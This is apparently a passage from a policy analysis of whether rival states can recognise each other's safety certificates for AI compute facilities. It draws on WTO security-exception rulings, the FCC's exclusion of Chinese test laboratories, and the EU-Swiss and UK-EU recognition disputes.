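Suppose a company from A applies for a licence to sell model access in B, and submits a certificate that its operator halted a training run in eight minutes. B's regulator could refuse it on the ground that it does not accept certificates from A, but that refusal would be easy to challenge, because it applies to the whole country and leaves the company nothing to correct.

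In a better reply, B would explain that nobody from outside A watched the test, and that B requires an outside witness for sites in C as well. B would also offer to accept a new test witnessed by a certification body from a third country, and give a date for its decision. If A then kept the witness out, B could show that the company had a fair chance and that A's government had blocked it. GATS contains no exact equivalent of the TBT duty to send precise and complete results, but written reasons would help B show that it had acted objectively. They take little effort to provide, and Russia lost more individual findings for failing to give them than for any other reason.

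A is unlikely to get a quick remedy. Ukraine waited more than four years for a final ruling, and a compute facility certificate would have expired several times in that period. WTO rulings normally require a state to change its behaviour in future and do not compensate companies for lost sales. If the state does not comply, the winning state can ask for permission to retaliate, for example by raising tariffs.

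A might not even get that far. The Appellate Body has had no members since late 2020, because the United States blocked new appointments. If B lost before a panel, it could appeal to a body that cannot hear the case, and the ruling would not take effect. Some WTO members, including China and the EU, have agreed to use a substitute appeal process for disputes among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

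B faces a larger difficulty if its evidence came from spies, because it may be unable to give its real reason for refusing. The preamble to the TBT Agreement, in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, recognises a state's right to protect its essential security, but B would need an actual security exception to excuse a breach.

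## When national security excuses a refusal

GATT and GATS each contain a security exception, a clause that lets a state break its trade obligations to protect its essential security interests. B could use GATT's Article XXI for servers and chips, and GATS's Article XIV *bis* for cloud computing and model access. Every WTO panel that has ruled on these clauses has found that a state can't settle a dispute just by invoking national security. The United States rejects those rulings, with little consequence because nobody can complete an appeal.

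### What a state may judge for itself

Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025), in *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, reprint both clauses. Each has three parts:

- A state can withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.
- A state can take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect those interests, but only in certain listed circumstances.
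- A state can carry out its duties under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace, for example by applying sanctions.

B would mainly rely on the clause about necessary action. Under GATT, the action must relate to nuclear materials, relate to trade in arms and other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The GATS conditions are similar, but they cover services that provision a military establishment and do not mention arms. GATS also requires states to inform the WTO's services council about such measures as fully as possible.

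If B's evidence came from spies, the clause on information means B doesn't have to reveal it. But no panel has settled how a state that keeps its evidence secret can prove the rest of its defence.

Governments disagree about how much the words "which it considers" let a state decide for itself. Russia and the United States have argued that each state judges everything for itself, including whether an emergency exists. On the narrowest reading, a state judges only whether its action is necessary. Ikeda (2023) also sets out a middle reading, under which a state judges both whether its action is necessary and what its essential security interests are.

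### Whether the exception covers product rules

The TBT Agreement has no matching exception. It lists national security as a legitimate aim of a product rule and as a reason to depart from international guidance on conformity assessment. This gives B less protection than an exception would, because a panel, not B, would decide whether the rule was stricter than necessary.

Lawyers dispute whether B could use GATT's Article XXI against a claim under the TBT Agreement. The article begins "Nothing in this Agreement", which most naturally means GATT alone. Negotiators wrote separate security exceptions into GATS and the WTO's intellectual property agreement, but gave the TBT Agreement only the part about withholding information. In B's favour, the TBT preamble recognises essential security, and it would be odd if B could lawfully ban A's servers in wartime under GATT yet break the TBT Agreement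 by declining to inspect them.

The WTO's Appellate Body has let states use GATT's general exceptions outside GATT only where the other legal text pointed to them. The TBT preamble might be enough, but no panel appears to have decided whether it is. B should therefore make sure that any refusal of a server certificate can be justified under the ordinary TBT rules.

### The test from the Russian transit case

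No WTO panel interpreted a security exception until April 2019, in a case Ukraine brought against Russia. Russia had made Ukrainian lorries and trains heading for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan detour through Belarus, and had banned some goods from crossing Russia at all. It did not answer Ukraine's specific complaints, and argued that the panel had no power to review a security measure.

The panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* ruled that a state cannot decide for itself whether it meets the listed circumstances, because that would make the list pointless. In support, it cited the 1947 negotiations, in which an American delegate warned that an exception for any measure relating to security "would permit anything under the sun".

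The panel's test has four steps:

1. There must be a war or other emergency in international relations, and the panel decides whether there is. An emergency can be an armed conflict, the latent threat of one, a serious crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic quarrels don't count unless they give rise to military or public order interests.
2. The state must have acted during the emergency. The panel decides this too.
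3. The state must say which essential security interests are at stake. It can choose them, but only in good faith, and it must explain more the further the situation is from war.
4. The measure must be a plausible way to protect those interests. It fails only if it is too remote from the emergency for the state's explanation to be believable.

If the measure passes, the state alone decides whether it is necessary.

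Russia won, although it had described the emergency only as a "hypothetical question" to avoid disclosing information. The panel found this "minimally satisfactory" because the conflict was public and the UN General Assembly had recognised it. Russia also suspended railway certificates during the same conflict, but it did not use the national security defence in the dispute over them.

### What later panels did with the test

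A 2020 ruling is the most useful for judging whether a refusal is plausible. Saudi Arabia had cut all ties with Qatar in June 2017, accusing it of supporting terrorism. A pirate broadcaster in Saudi Arabia then began copying the channels of beIN, a Qatari sports broadcaster. Saudi measures kept beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers to sue, and the authorities did not prosecute the pirate.

The panel accepted that there was an emergency. It excused the obstacles to hiring lawyers because they fitted a wider policy of ending all contact with Qataris. It did not excuse the failure to prosecute the piracy, since Saudi officials could have prosecuted it without dealing with any Qatari. The piracy also hurt companies from other countries, so it was hard to see how tolerating it protected Saudi Arabia from terrorism.

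In December 2022, WTO panels rejected American security defences in five disputes. Four concerned extra American duties on steel and aluminium, imposed in 2018. *US duties on steel and aluminium products held WTO-illegal* (Raja, 2022) reports that China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye brought one case each, and that the same three people decided all four. The United States argued that a worldwide glut of steel threatened an American industry its armed forces might need. The panels did not consider the glut an emergency in international relations.

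The fifth dispute concerned a US requirement that goods from Hong Kong carry a mark of origin reading "China", introduced after China tightened its control over Hong Kong in 2020. The panel acknowledged the tension over human rights and Hong Kong's autonomy. But it held that an emergency meant a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in relations, and found none because the United States and Hong Kong were still trading and cooperating in many areas. The panel decided the case under GATT and did not rule on Hong Kong's claim under the TBT Agreement.

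| Ruling | Emergency? | Did the security defence succeed? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's transit bans (2019) | Yes | Yes | WTO members adopted the ruling |
| Saudi Arabia and Qatar (2020) | Yes | For the obstacles to hiring lawyers, but not for the failure to prosecute | Saudi Arabia appealed, and the two sides later settled |
| US steel and aluminium duties (four rulings, 2022) | No | No | The United States appealed |
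| US origin marking (2022) | No | No | The United States appealed |

The Office of the US Trade Representative replied on the day the steel rulings came out that national security issues "cannot be reviewed in WTO dispute settlement" (USTR, 2022). The Biden administration said it did not intend to lift the duties, according to AIST's *WTO Rejects Section 232 Steel and Aluminum Tariffs*.

In December 2023, a panel ruled against Türkiye's retaliation for the same duties. It found that the United States had imposed those duties for national security reasons, so Türkiye could not retaliate as if they were ordinary emergency protection for an industry. Trade Law Daily's *WTO Says Turkey's Retaliatory Duties on US Section 232 Measures Violate Global* (2023) describes this as at odds with the 2022 rulings. The rulings may conflict less than they seem to, because a state can act for security reasons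 and still fail to show that there was an emergency.

No WTO panel appears to have ruled on a security exception in 2025 or 2026. The closest case was China's challenge to American clean energy tax credits, decided in January 2026. ASIL's *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives* explains that the United States defended the credits on grounds of public morals, not security. The United States lost. South Centre's *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026) counts 24 other members that had reserved the right to take part in the case.

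### How B's refusal would fare

Suppose B refuses every certificate from auditors based in A, and A takes the case to a panel.

B would probably find an emergency the hardest part of the defence to prove. Neither rivalry nor a race to build better AI is enough. If A and B still trade heavily and their leaders still meet, a panel that followed the Hong Kong ruling would probably reject the defence. B would have a much stronger case if the two countries' troops had clashed, or if A's hackers had shut down B's power stations and B had broken off relations.

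The clause requires both an essential security interest and an emergency in international relations. B could argue that a stolen model might help someone attack its population, and protecting the population is certainly an essential security interest. But the danger from AI might be grave even if relations between the two states have not broken down. The steel rulings suggest that a worldwide problem is not an emergency in international relations just because a government considers it serious.

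B's certificate rule may also come too early to qualify for the exception, which covers measures that a state takes during an emergency. B needs the rule as a precaution in peacetime, because it can't recover a model that thieves have already copied.

The test also gives B a bad incentive. The Saudi panel treated the breaking of ties as evidence of an emergency, despite Japan's objection that this was circular. A state that cut off all contact with A might therefore have a stronger defence than B, which refuses only one kind of certificate and still talks to A.

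#### Whether it matters that the site serves the military

B doesn't need an emergency to restrict trade that supplies a military establishment. For example, if B's companies want to ship chips to a site that trains targeting software for A's army, B could block the shipment under GATT's military supply clause, which covers indirect supply and isn't limited to a state's own forces. The 2019 panel indicated that such a measure would need a close and genuine relationship to the supply, so B should have evidence of what the chips are for.

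The clause is much less help when B refuses something from A. If a shop in B rents a chatbot that runs at the same site, the service supplies the shop and is not military provisioning, even if A's army uses the hall next door. B could still cite the army's presence when explaining why it distrusts the site's auditors.

#### Whether B can refuse every auditor from A

If there is an emergency, B would probably win on this point. A's security services could give secret orders to any auditor in A, so refusing all of A's auditors is a plausible precaution. B wouldn't have to show that a narrower refusal would fail, because it is up to B to decide what is necessary.

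The scope of B's refusal should still match its stated reason. If B fears that auditors in A could be pressured, it can plausibly refuse their certificates even for sites in a third country, C. It would have more trouble explaining why it also refused a certificate from an independent auditor from C who had visited a site in A. If B also refused A's certificates for toasters, a panel might suspect that B was protecting its own toaster makers.

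Without an emergency, B could try the general exceptions in GATT and GATS, which cover aims such as protecting human life and maintaining public order. Bao (2026) examines how WTO adjudicators have handled security claims of this kind, with energy security as the main example. In 2018 a panel considered an EU rule that required foreign-controlled gas pipeline operators to show that they would not endanger energy supplies before a regulator could certify them. The EU defended the rule, as three member states applied it, on public order grounds, and the panel rejected that defence.

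Under the general exceptions, the panel judges whether a refusal is necessary and whether it discriminates unfairly. A blanket refusal is therefore risky, and B would do better to refuse certificates one at a time, with reasons. B could prepare both this defence and the national security defence, but it would have to decide before the first refusal how much to put in writing.

### What a ruling is worth without an appeal court

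The Appellate Body normally needs three members to hear an appeal, and two of its last three members' terms expired in December 2019, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitration in the WTO* (2020). Lawyers call it "appealing into the void" when a losing state appeals anyway to keep a ruling from taking effect. *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232* concludes that the American appeal put the steel cases on hold indefinitely and left the United States free to keep the duties.

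On 24 November 2026, a group of 132 members proposed filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body for the 102nd time, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused again. It says the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and it has listed 56 examples.

Some WTO members use a substitute appeal process, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten hear each appeal, and the members accept the result as binding. Cambodia joined in September 2026, bringing the MPIA to 62 members with 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The members include China, the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia, Brazil, Mexico, Switzerland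 and Ukraine.

If state B refuses state A's certificates, A's prospects at the WTO depend on who B is. If A were China and B the EU, A could get a final ruling, because both have joined the WTO's interim appeal arrangement, and could ask for permission to retaliate if B ignored it. The United States has not joined. If it were B, it could block a final ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case, and continue refusing certificates. A could retaliate without permission, as Türkiye did over US steel tariffs, but it might then lose a case brought against it.

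A panel ruling can still be useful in negotiations. In July 2026 a WTO panel ruled on Turkish measures against Chinese electric cars, and China and Türkiye have asked the WTO to delay adopting the ruling until 17 December while they talk. Qatar and Saudi Arabia settled their case after restoring relations. If a panel rejected B's reasons, B might likewise agree to let a third country's auditors into the process, although nothing would force it to.

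### How much panels should defer

In March 2026 the United States proposed that WTO members adopt an official interpretation of the security exceptions. A panel would only note that a state had invoked an exception, without reviewing the invocation. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) quotes the United States as arguing that governments are responsible for their people's security, that a trade organisation is the wrong place to debate it, and that litigation is futile because no state will withdraw a measure it believes it needs.

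This argument has some force for compute facilities. Three trade adjudicators are badly placed to judge whether A's security services control an auditor, and the best evidence may be secret. The steel cases also support the prediction that rulings would be futile, since the duties stayed in place afterward. But that was partly because the United States had blocked appointments to the court that would have heard its appeal.

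Davies argues in *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* that the text of the clause does not support the American position. The practical objection is that this position would let any state escape any obligation by citing security. James Bacchus, a former chairman of the Appellate Body, warns in an essay for the Cato Institute that the exceptions could become the rules. This is a serious risk with AI because a government can find a security reason to restrict almost any product that uses it. B could shut out A's cloud companies to protect its own and claim that it did so for security.

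The 2019 test already gives B a great deal of deference. A panel asks whether there is an emergency and whether B's explanation is believable, and B can give a believable explanation without revealing a source. The panel doesn't ask whether A's auditors are actually compromised or whether B could have done something milder. For rivals, the test's weakness is the emergency requirement, because some of the most reasonable precautions against AI theft should be taken in peacetime. Full deference would solve that problem, but A would lose even the right to a believable explanation.

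The Biden administration suggested a compromise in December 2024. A state harmed by a security measure could bring a "non-violation" claim, asking for compensation for lost trade without arguing that the measure was unlawful. B could keep refusing A's certificates, but might have to lower a tariff on something else in return. This would discourage false security claims without making B defend the intelligence behind its refusal. The March 2026 proposal, as quoted, does not include this idea. WTO members do not appear to have adopted an official interpretation, which would need the support of three-quarters of them.

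A and B could choose how far their recognition agreement defers to each state's judgment of its own security. Weiler and colleagues compare the security clauses in several trade agreements. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada has no list of qualifying circumstances, so a state can take whatever measures it considers necessary for its essential security. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, whose 15 members include China, Japan and Australia, keeps a list but adds the protection of critical infrastructure such as communications and power, whether publicly or privately owned.

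An infrastructure clause would suit B better than GATT's security exception, because B could use it before a crisis. It would suit A better than a clause with no list, because B would have to link each refusal to a danger facing particular infrastructure. The clause would govern only the duties in the recognition agreement, so A could still bring a WTO case over the same refusal.

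## What happens when recognition is withheld

B's regulator also needs to know what a refusal would lead to, whatever a trade panel might eventually decide. The United States already refuses test reports from dozens of Chinese laboratories and plans to refuse reports from all Chinese laboratories from December 2028. The EU's treatment of Swiss medical devices and Britain's treatment of EU product marks help separate the effects of refusal from the effects of rivalry.

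### How the FCC let Chinese laboratories in and then shut them out

Most devices that transmit radio signals, such as phones and wireless cameras, need approval under the FCC's rules before anyone can sell them in the United States. An accreditation body vouches for a laboratory, the laboratory tests a sample of the device, and a telecommunications certification body checks the laboratory's report and grants the approval. B would rely on a similar chain for A's data centres.

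Until 2014 the FCC recognised laboratories only in countries that had a recognition agreement with the United States. It then created a way to recognise accredited laboratories elsewhere, and went on to recognise hundreds, according to the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026). China has no such agreement, so its laboratories benefited greatly from the change. In 2025 they tested 82 per cent of US electronics, and American laboratories tested about 4 per cent, according to FCC chairman Brendan Carr, as quoted in The Express Tribune's *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026), a Reuters report.

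The FCC never opened certification as widely as testing. Its rules effectively exclude certification bodies in countries without a mutual recognition agreement, so a Chinese laboratory could test a phone, but a body in the United States or a partner country had to approve it.

The FCC began to reverse course in May 2025. Its 2025 order requires every recognised laboratory, certification body and accreditation body to certify that no "prohibited entity" owns, controls or directs it, and to report anyone who holds 5 per cent or more of its shares or votes. Communications Daily's *Costs of Bad Labs Rules Should Be Minimal FCC Says* (2025) gives the FCC's estimate of the paperwork for each of 706 recognised bodies: two hours of a lawyer's time and eight hours of office work a year. That comes to $1,056 each, or about $750,000 in all. The estimate excludes what a manufacturer pays when it has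 to replace a laboratory that has lost recognition.

The FCC considered refusing every laboratory in countries without an agreement, but postponed this because it thought the ownership rule reduced the danger. It then enforced the rule one laboratory at a time. In February 2026 it removed four in mainland China over their ties to the Chinese government, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Withdraws Four Product Test Lab Approvals Citing Control by ‘Foreign Adversary’* (2026). By the end of April it had refused or removed 23, according to an FCC (2026) press release.

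The FCC's final rule (2026), adopted on 30 April, favours laboratories in the United States and in "reciprocal economies", meaning those with a recognition agreement or a similar trade deal. Devices that use new technologies need guidance from FCC staff before approval, and the wait can last several months. Under the rule, devices tested in a favoured laboratory join a shorter queue, and fewer kinds of device need the guidance.

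The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to stop recognising laboratories, certification bodies and accreditation bodies in countries that have no mutual recognition agreement (MRA) with the United States. It also asked whether to charge $20,000 in the meantime for each application that relied on one of those laboratories. The *In Compliance Magazine* article "FCC Adopts Rules Prohibiting the Use of Testing Labs in Non-MRA Countries" wrongly reported the ban as adopted, when the FCC was still asking for comments on it.

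On 29 October 2026, the FCC adopted a ban on recognising laboratories, certification bodies and accreditation bodies in non-reciprocal economies, effective 1 December 2028. According to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to revoke FCC restrictions on China-based testing, certification bodies* (2026), the rules also forbid FCC-related testing, certification and accreditation in those economies. A laboratory in a partner country therefore couldn't get around the ban by sending engineers to test phones in Shenzhen.

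### Security and reciprocity are different reasons

On security, Carr argues that laboratories see confidential details of new products, often months before the products go on sale. A hostile laboratory could steal a design or approve unsafe equipment. The US Justice Department had warned the FCC that foreign adversaries could exploit the programme on a broad scale.

The FCC also wants laboratories that have to answer its questions, and American law can compel those in the United States to do so. The FCC complains that companies in non-reciprocal economies have escaped responsibility for repeated violations by abusing the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on delivering legal papers abroad. B would have the same trouble with an auditor in A that ignored B's letters.

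The case for reciprocity is commercial. Carr argued in an FCC (2026) announcement that the United States should not recognise laboratories in countries that have not agreed to recognise American ones. RF Safety Laboratory, a testing company, suggested refusing recognition to laboratories in any country that requires local testing for its own market. Other commenters warned that recognising foreign laboratories without reciprocity was eroding American testing capacity.

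China's commerce ministry replied that Chinese laboratories provide cheap, useful testing for manufacturers worldwide. It accused the United States of using regulation to force testing back to American soil, and predicted higher costs and slower product launches for American companies. It also said it had repeatedly proposed talks on a recognition agreement and that the American side had responded negatively. If the ministry's account is accurate, the United States is refusing Chinese laboratories because there is no recognition agreement, after declining to negotiate one.

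The ministry is probably right about costs. American and partner laboratories tested only about 16 per cent of devices in 2024. If the number of devices stays the same and all testing moves to these laboratories, they will have to test about six times as many. The Chinese research institute CAICT noted that the proposed $20,000 fee was far more than a full set of FCC tests costs. The American laboratories' trade group asked the FCC to draft the ban more narrowly, according to Law360's *FCC Urged To Revise Test Rule Language*.

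The security argument is fairly strong for an American company's secret prototype. It is weaker for a product that a Chinese company designed and a Chinese factory will build, because the people who might steal the design already have it. The FCC's reciprocity test is also a poor measure of danger. CAICT points out that it would shut out laboratories in India, Thailand and the Philippines, which few Americans regard as adversaries. If the United States signed an agreement with China, privately owned Chinese laboratories would qualify as "trusted" under the April rule without changing how they work.

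B's regulator should therefore decide whether it fears A's security services or only wants fair treatment for its own auditors. A promise from A to accept B's certificates does nothing to reduce that fear. If the regulator only wants fair treatment, it shouldn't describe every auditor in A as a spy, because the accusation would be hard to take back once A agreed to a deal.

### Refusing a laboratory for its conduct, its owners or its address

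In November 2026 the FCC removed the laboratory SGS-CSTC Shenzhen from its device testing program. The laboratory's parent is a joint venture between SGS, a large Swiss testing company, and a Chinese state-owned group. D'Attaray (2026) reports in *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake* that the decision followed a July order opening the case. The FCC based the removal on the state's stake in the company, so it didn't need to find a false report. In the SLG-CPC case, by contrast, the FCC complained that a laboratory had reused test data.

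| Reason for refusal | Example | What the regulator has to show | Who can put it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | SLG-CPC | The laboratory submitted false or copied results | The laboratory, if it can regain trust |
| Ownership | SGS-CSTC Shenzhen | A prohibited owner has a stake or control | The owners, by selling |
| Location | Every laboratory in China from December 2028 | The country has no reciprocal agreement | Only the two governments |

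Refusing recognition because of a laboratory's conduct is the fairest approach, but the regulator can act only after the harm is done and the cheating is detected. Refusal based on ownership can come earlier, and the regulator needs no access to the laboratory because the evidence is in company records. However, it punishes honest laboratories that have the wrong shareholder and misses private ones that a government could pressure. The ownership rule also left most of the testing trade in place. *US FCC plan to bar Chinese testing labs could disrupt global electronics* (Ma, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the FCC found a substantial majority of China-based laboratories still testing for the American market in 2026.

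Refusing recognition because of a laboratory's location closes that gap but gives laboratories no reason to behave well. A careful private laboratory in Shenzhen and a fraudulent one next door will lose recognition on the same day. The careful one could spend the next two years improving its work and gain nothing in the American market.

For compute facilities, B could use all three reasons, each in different cases. It could strike off an auditor in A for a false halt-test report, and refuse auditors in which A's government has a stake. It could refuse other auditors based in A only for claims where pressure from A's government is the main worry, such as whether the site is hiding military work. An auditor that reported honestly on the other claims would keep some business in B, which it could lose by reporting falsely.

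### How China retaliated

On 5 August 2026, before the October vote, China withdrew a small part of its own recognition by suspending follow-up inspections by U.S.-based certification bodies under the China Compulsory Certification (CCC) scheme. Many products need a CCC mark before anyone can sell them in China, and inspectors keep visiting the factory after the certificate is issued. The scheme covers 106 types of product, according to Xinhua's *China suspends CCC follow-up inspections by U.S.-based certification bodies* (2026).

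The Chinese text of the announcement specifies that certification bodies designated by China had been hiring bodies in the United States to make some of these visits, and that the government told them to stop, according to 凤凰网's *中方对美反制清单公布* (2026), a news page that carries the state broadcaster's report. The Chinese bodies now presumably have to send their own inspectors to American factories or hire someone from a third country.

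China also banned everyone on its territory from doing business with Compliance Testing, a laboratory company in Mesa, Arizona. The commerce ministry accused it of helping the FCC act against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China places U.S. firm Compliance Testing LLC on countermeasure list* (2026), but didn't explain how. An auditing firm in B could likewise lose all its customers in A if it gave B's regulator evidence against A's auditors.

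DIGITIMES's *China halts US-based factory audits for CCC certification amid raging tech feud* (2026) describes certification as a new front in the technology conflict, but most of the measures China announced alongside the halt did not concern certification. China also tightened export controls on drones and drone parts bound for the United States, opened a security investigation into imported printers and copiers that contain foreign system software, and sanctioned six American organisations for supporting measures against forced labour in Xinjiang.

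Besides the laboratory rules, the Chinese ministry objected to FCC restrictions on telecoms companies, drones, routers, undersea cables, robots and power inverters, and to an American decision on 31 July to blacklist more than 40 Chinese entities over alleged forced labour. It is therefore unclear how much of the package responded to the laboratory rules. China called its response restrained, and the day after the October vote it threatened further measures.

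China may have looked beyond certification because it had little recognition to withdraw. The two countries had no agreement, so American bodies carried out some visits under contract to Chinese bodies, while Chinese laboratories tested most of America's electronics. To retaliate in that position, a state has to withhold something else the other side needs. If B refuses A's facility certificates, A may hold back minerals or machine parts instead of refusing B's certificates.

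### How Switzerland lost its medical device annex

Friendly states withhold recognition too. The EU and Switzerland have had a recognition agreement since 2002 that covers some 20 types of product. On 26 May 2021 a stricter EU law on medical devices began to apply, but the agreement's medical device chapter still referred to the old one. Both sides had to agree to update the chapter, and the EU wouldn't do so without progress on a broader treaty about Switzerland's place in the EU market. The Swiss government broke off talks on that treaty the day the new law took effect.

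The EU then treated Swiss manufacturers like those of any other outside country. They had to appoint a representative inside the EU and change their labels, and the EU no longer accepted certificates from Swiss bodies. Swiss Medtech, the industry's association, estimated that this would cost its members 114 million Swiss francs at first, or about 2 per cent of the industry's annual exports to the EU, and 75 million a year afterwards. By those estimates, the first five years cost about 414 million francs.

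The EU had no complaint about the quality of Swiss auditors, and Switzerland had even rewritten its rules to match the new EU law. The EU was refusing recognition to gain something else, and B might be tempted to do the same. If B rejected the certificate of an operator in A over a fishing dispute, the operator would learn that good security isn't worth the effort.

Switzerland kept accepting EU certificates rather than retaliating, because its hospitals depended on imported devices, but it required foreign manufacturers to appoint a representative in Switzerland. In 2022 the Swiss parliament also told the government to prepare to accept devices approved outside Europe, for example by the American FDA. A state that loses one partner's recognition may look for other partners, and the original partner then loses influence over that state's rules.

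Both sides lost information as well. The Swiss medicines regulator lost access to the EU's shared device database and its place in joint market surveillance, through which national authorities tell each other about faulty products. Switzerland had to build its own database.

Restoring recognition has been slow. In December 2024 negotiators finished a larger package of agreements that would update the product chapters. It needs approval in Switzerland, probably including a popular vote, and does not appear to be in force yet. The talks covered subjects from immigration to electricity, so the medical device industry had to wait for politicians to settle unrelated questions.

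The Swiss medical device chapter stopped working without being cancelled, because one side changed its rules and then declined to update the text. If A and B signed an annex listing today's AI security rules, either could let it lapse in the same way within a year or two, without having to give notice or explain itself. This is another reason to keep existing certificates valid while the joint committee catches up with new rules.

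### How Britain accepted EU marks without getting anything back

Britain left the EU's product system at the end of 2020 and created its own mark, UKCA, to replace the EU's CE mark. The British government planned to stop accepting CE marks after a year, but it postponed that deadline several times as businesses complained about paying twice to have the same goods assessed. In 2023 it dropped the deadline for most products, and a law that took effect in October 2024 lets manufacturers use the CE mark indefinitely under 21 sets of product rules. Medical devices and construction products have separate arrangements.

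Britain goes further than mutual recognition of assessments by accepting goods that EU bodies have checked against EU rules, even where British rules differ. This saves manufacturers a second audit and keeps imports flowing. But Britain has little say over those rules, and manufacturers who sell in both markets have little reason to buy a British certificate.

The EU has not reciprocated. Since January 2021 it has refused assessments by British bodies where its laws require independent assessment. Some of these bodies had prepared by opening offices inside the EU. BSI, for example, moved its EU medical device certificates to a Dutch subsidiary. The manufacturers kept their certificates and much of the expertise stayed within the same company, but the body legally responsible now answered to a Dutch regulator.

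One-sided acceptance made sense for Britain because it trusted the auditors. British officials had spent decades writing the rules with their EU counterparts, and they could still withdraw a dangerous product from sale. B has no such history with A and cannot withdraw a dangerous data centre there. B could still accept the work of auditors in C one-sidedly, since C is a friendly state with no large training sites and nothing to offer B in return. If C's auditors are good, B would gain useful reports and lose only bargaining leverage that it had no use for.

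### What would change at a data centre

When the FCC refuses a test report, the manufacturer can send another phone to a laboratory in a partner country. A data centre cannot be sent abroad for testing, so although refusal would have most of the same effects, some would take a different form and much more information would be lost.

#### A second audit might never happen

When a state refuses to accept a phone laboratory's results, the phone is usually tested again. If B refuses a certificate for a compute site in A, a second audit requires sending another team into the building. The fee should matter little to a company that has spent billions on chips. A would object mainly to showing the site's secrets to another group of outsiders. It might refuse to let them in, leaving the site with only the audit that B didn't believe.

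Because a facility certificate is made up of separate claims, B could ask for less than a full audit. If it doubted only the halt test, a team from C could repeat that test in an afternoon, and B would accept the rest of the certificate in the meantime. The FCC can't easily do this with a phone, because when it refuses a laboratory, it also refuses every measurement the laboratory made.

#### The work could move even though the building can't

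Testing companies are already preparing to send their customers to other laboratories. Bureau Veritas, a large French testing company, told clients that the FCC's plan affected some of its laboratories but that it had others in countries with reciprocal agreements. Zhou (2026) argues in *Not a Ban—a Squeeze* that the United States is using access to its market to push the services that support China's electronics industry out of China, and that the effects may go well beyond testing.

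An AI company in A could do something similar by renting chips at a certified site in C and training its next model there. B might welcome that, since C lets inspectors in. But the old site in A would continue with other work and be no safer than before. A company could also do most of the training at home, finish the last small part in C, and present C's certificate as if it covered the whole model. Unless B had records connecting every stage of training to a certified site, its refusal to recognize A's certificates would lead to better paperwork but not safer training.

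An auditing firm in A that B refused because of its address could also register an office in C and send the same people to the same sites. One defence is disclosure. The FCC's April rule requires laboratories and certification bodies to disclose how many employees work on FCC-recognised tasks and where they are. B should ask for the same, and should also ask where the auditors' families live if it's worried about pressure from A's security services.

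#### Retaliation would carry over, and the deadline might not work

A can retaliate against B for refusing a certificate whether or not the certified object can be moved. A could keep B's auditors out of its data centres, as China stopped the American inspectors' factory visits, or hit B in an unrelated industry. It might also punish the firm whose evidence led to the refusal. B could reduce this risk by keeping secret the identity of outside experts who help it judge a certificate, though there are so few experts in the field that A might guess who they were.

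The FCC has given China and the testing industry 25 months before its ban takes effect. That leaves time to negotiate a deal, but also to adapt without one. Each laboratory that opens in a partner country makes the ban less disruptive for American buyers and weakens China's case for an exception. By early December 2026, five weeks after the vote, the two governments had not announced any talks on an agreement.

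A delay is harder to justify for data centres than for phones. A phone that a Chinese laboratory approves in 2027 is probably harmless, but if B believed that thieves could steal the weights of a dangerous model from a site in A, it couldn't wait 25 months to act. It could immediately refuse the few certificates that worried it most and set a later date for the others. A threat to withhold recognition would also have to last through several generations of models. The EU and Switzerland needed three and a half years just to agree on a text, and in that time a model trained at the disputed site would become obsolete or be copied many times.

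#### B would know less about the site

If state B refuses to recognize a safety certificate for a compute facility in state A, and A doesn't let other inspectors in, B may be left with satellite pictures, whatever its spies can find, and the operator's own statements. By contrast, a regulator that rejects a phone's test report can still buy the phone and test it, or wait for complaints.

The gap would also grow with time, because nobody would be keeping a running total of unexplained computing. A site with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, so a year without accepted records leaves room for 17 forbidden training runs of 5 million chip-hours each. When A and B reconciled, auditors could recount the chips in a few days, but they might never reconstruct what had been run on them.

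B can avoid some of this by asking for the audit report, the raw measurements and the list of halls the auditor didn't enter, even if it refuses to grant any licence on the strength of A's certificate. Even a false report can be useful, since the FCC couldn't have caught SLG-CPC if it had refused to receive the laboratory's reports. The operator would want something in exchange for the data, such as a shorter wait when B reviews its next application, much as the FCC gives faster treatment to the laboratories it prefers.

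## Arrangements proposed for AI facilities

B has reason to look for an option between accepting and refusing A's certificates if refusal would leave its regulator relying on satellite images and guesswork. Researchers and governments have suggested several arrangements, and a few are already in force. They differ in who decides, what gets approved and what effect the approval has.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What gets approved | What approval brings |
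|---|---|---|---|
| International AI organisation (proposed in 2023) | An international body | A state's regulation of AI | Trade in AI products and chips with other approved states |
| US programme for trusted data centres (2024) | The US government | A data centre operator | Chip shipments without a licence for each one |
| US chip rule (November 2026) | The US government | A shipment, judged by its destination and the users of the computing | Permission for that shipment |
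| Paris Declaration (November 2026) | National authorities, with independent evaluators | AI models and their developers | No right to acceptance abroad |
| Recognition between rivals (not yet tried) | Auditors whom both states accept | A site, on one or more claims | Whatever the two states agree |

### Certifying states instead of sites

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole states. It would check whether A's government had put the agreed international rules into law and could reliably enforce them, but would not audit the training site in A.

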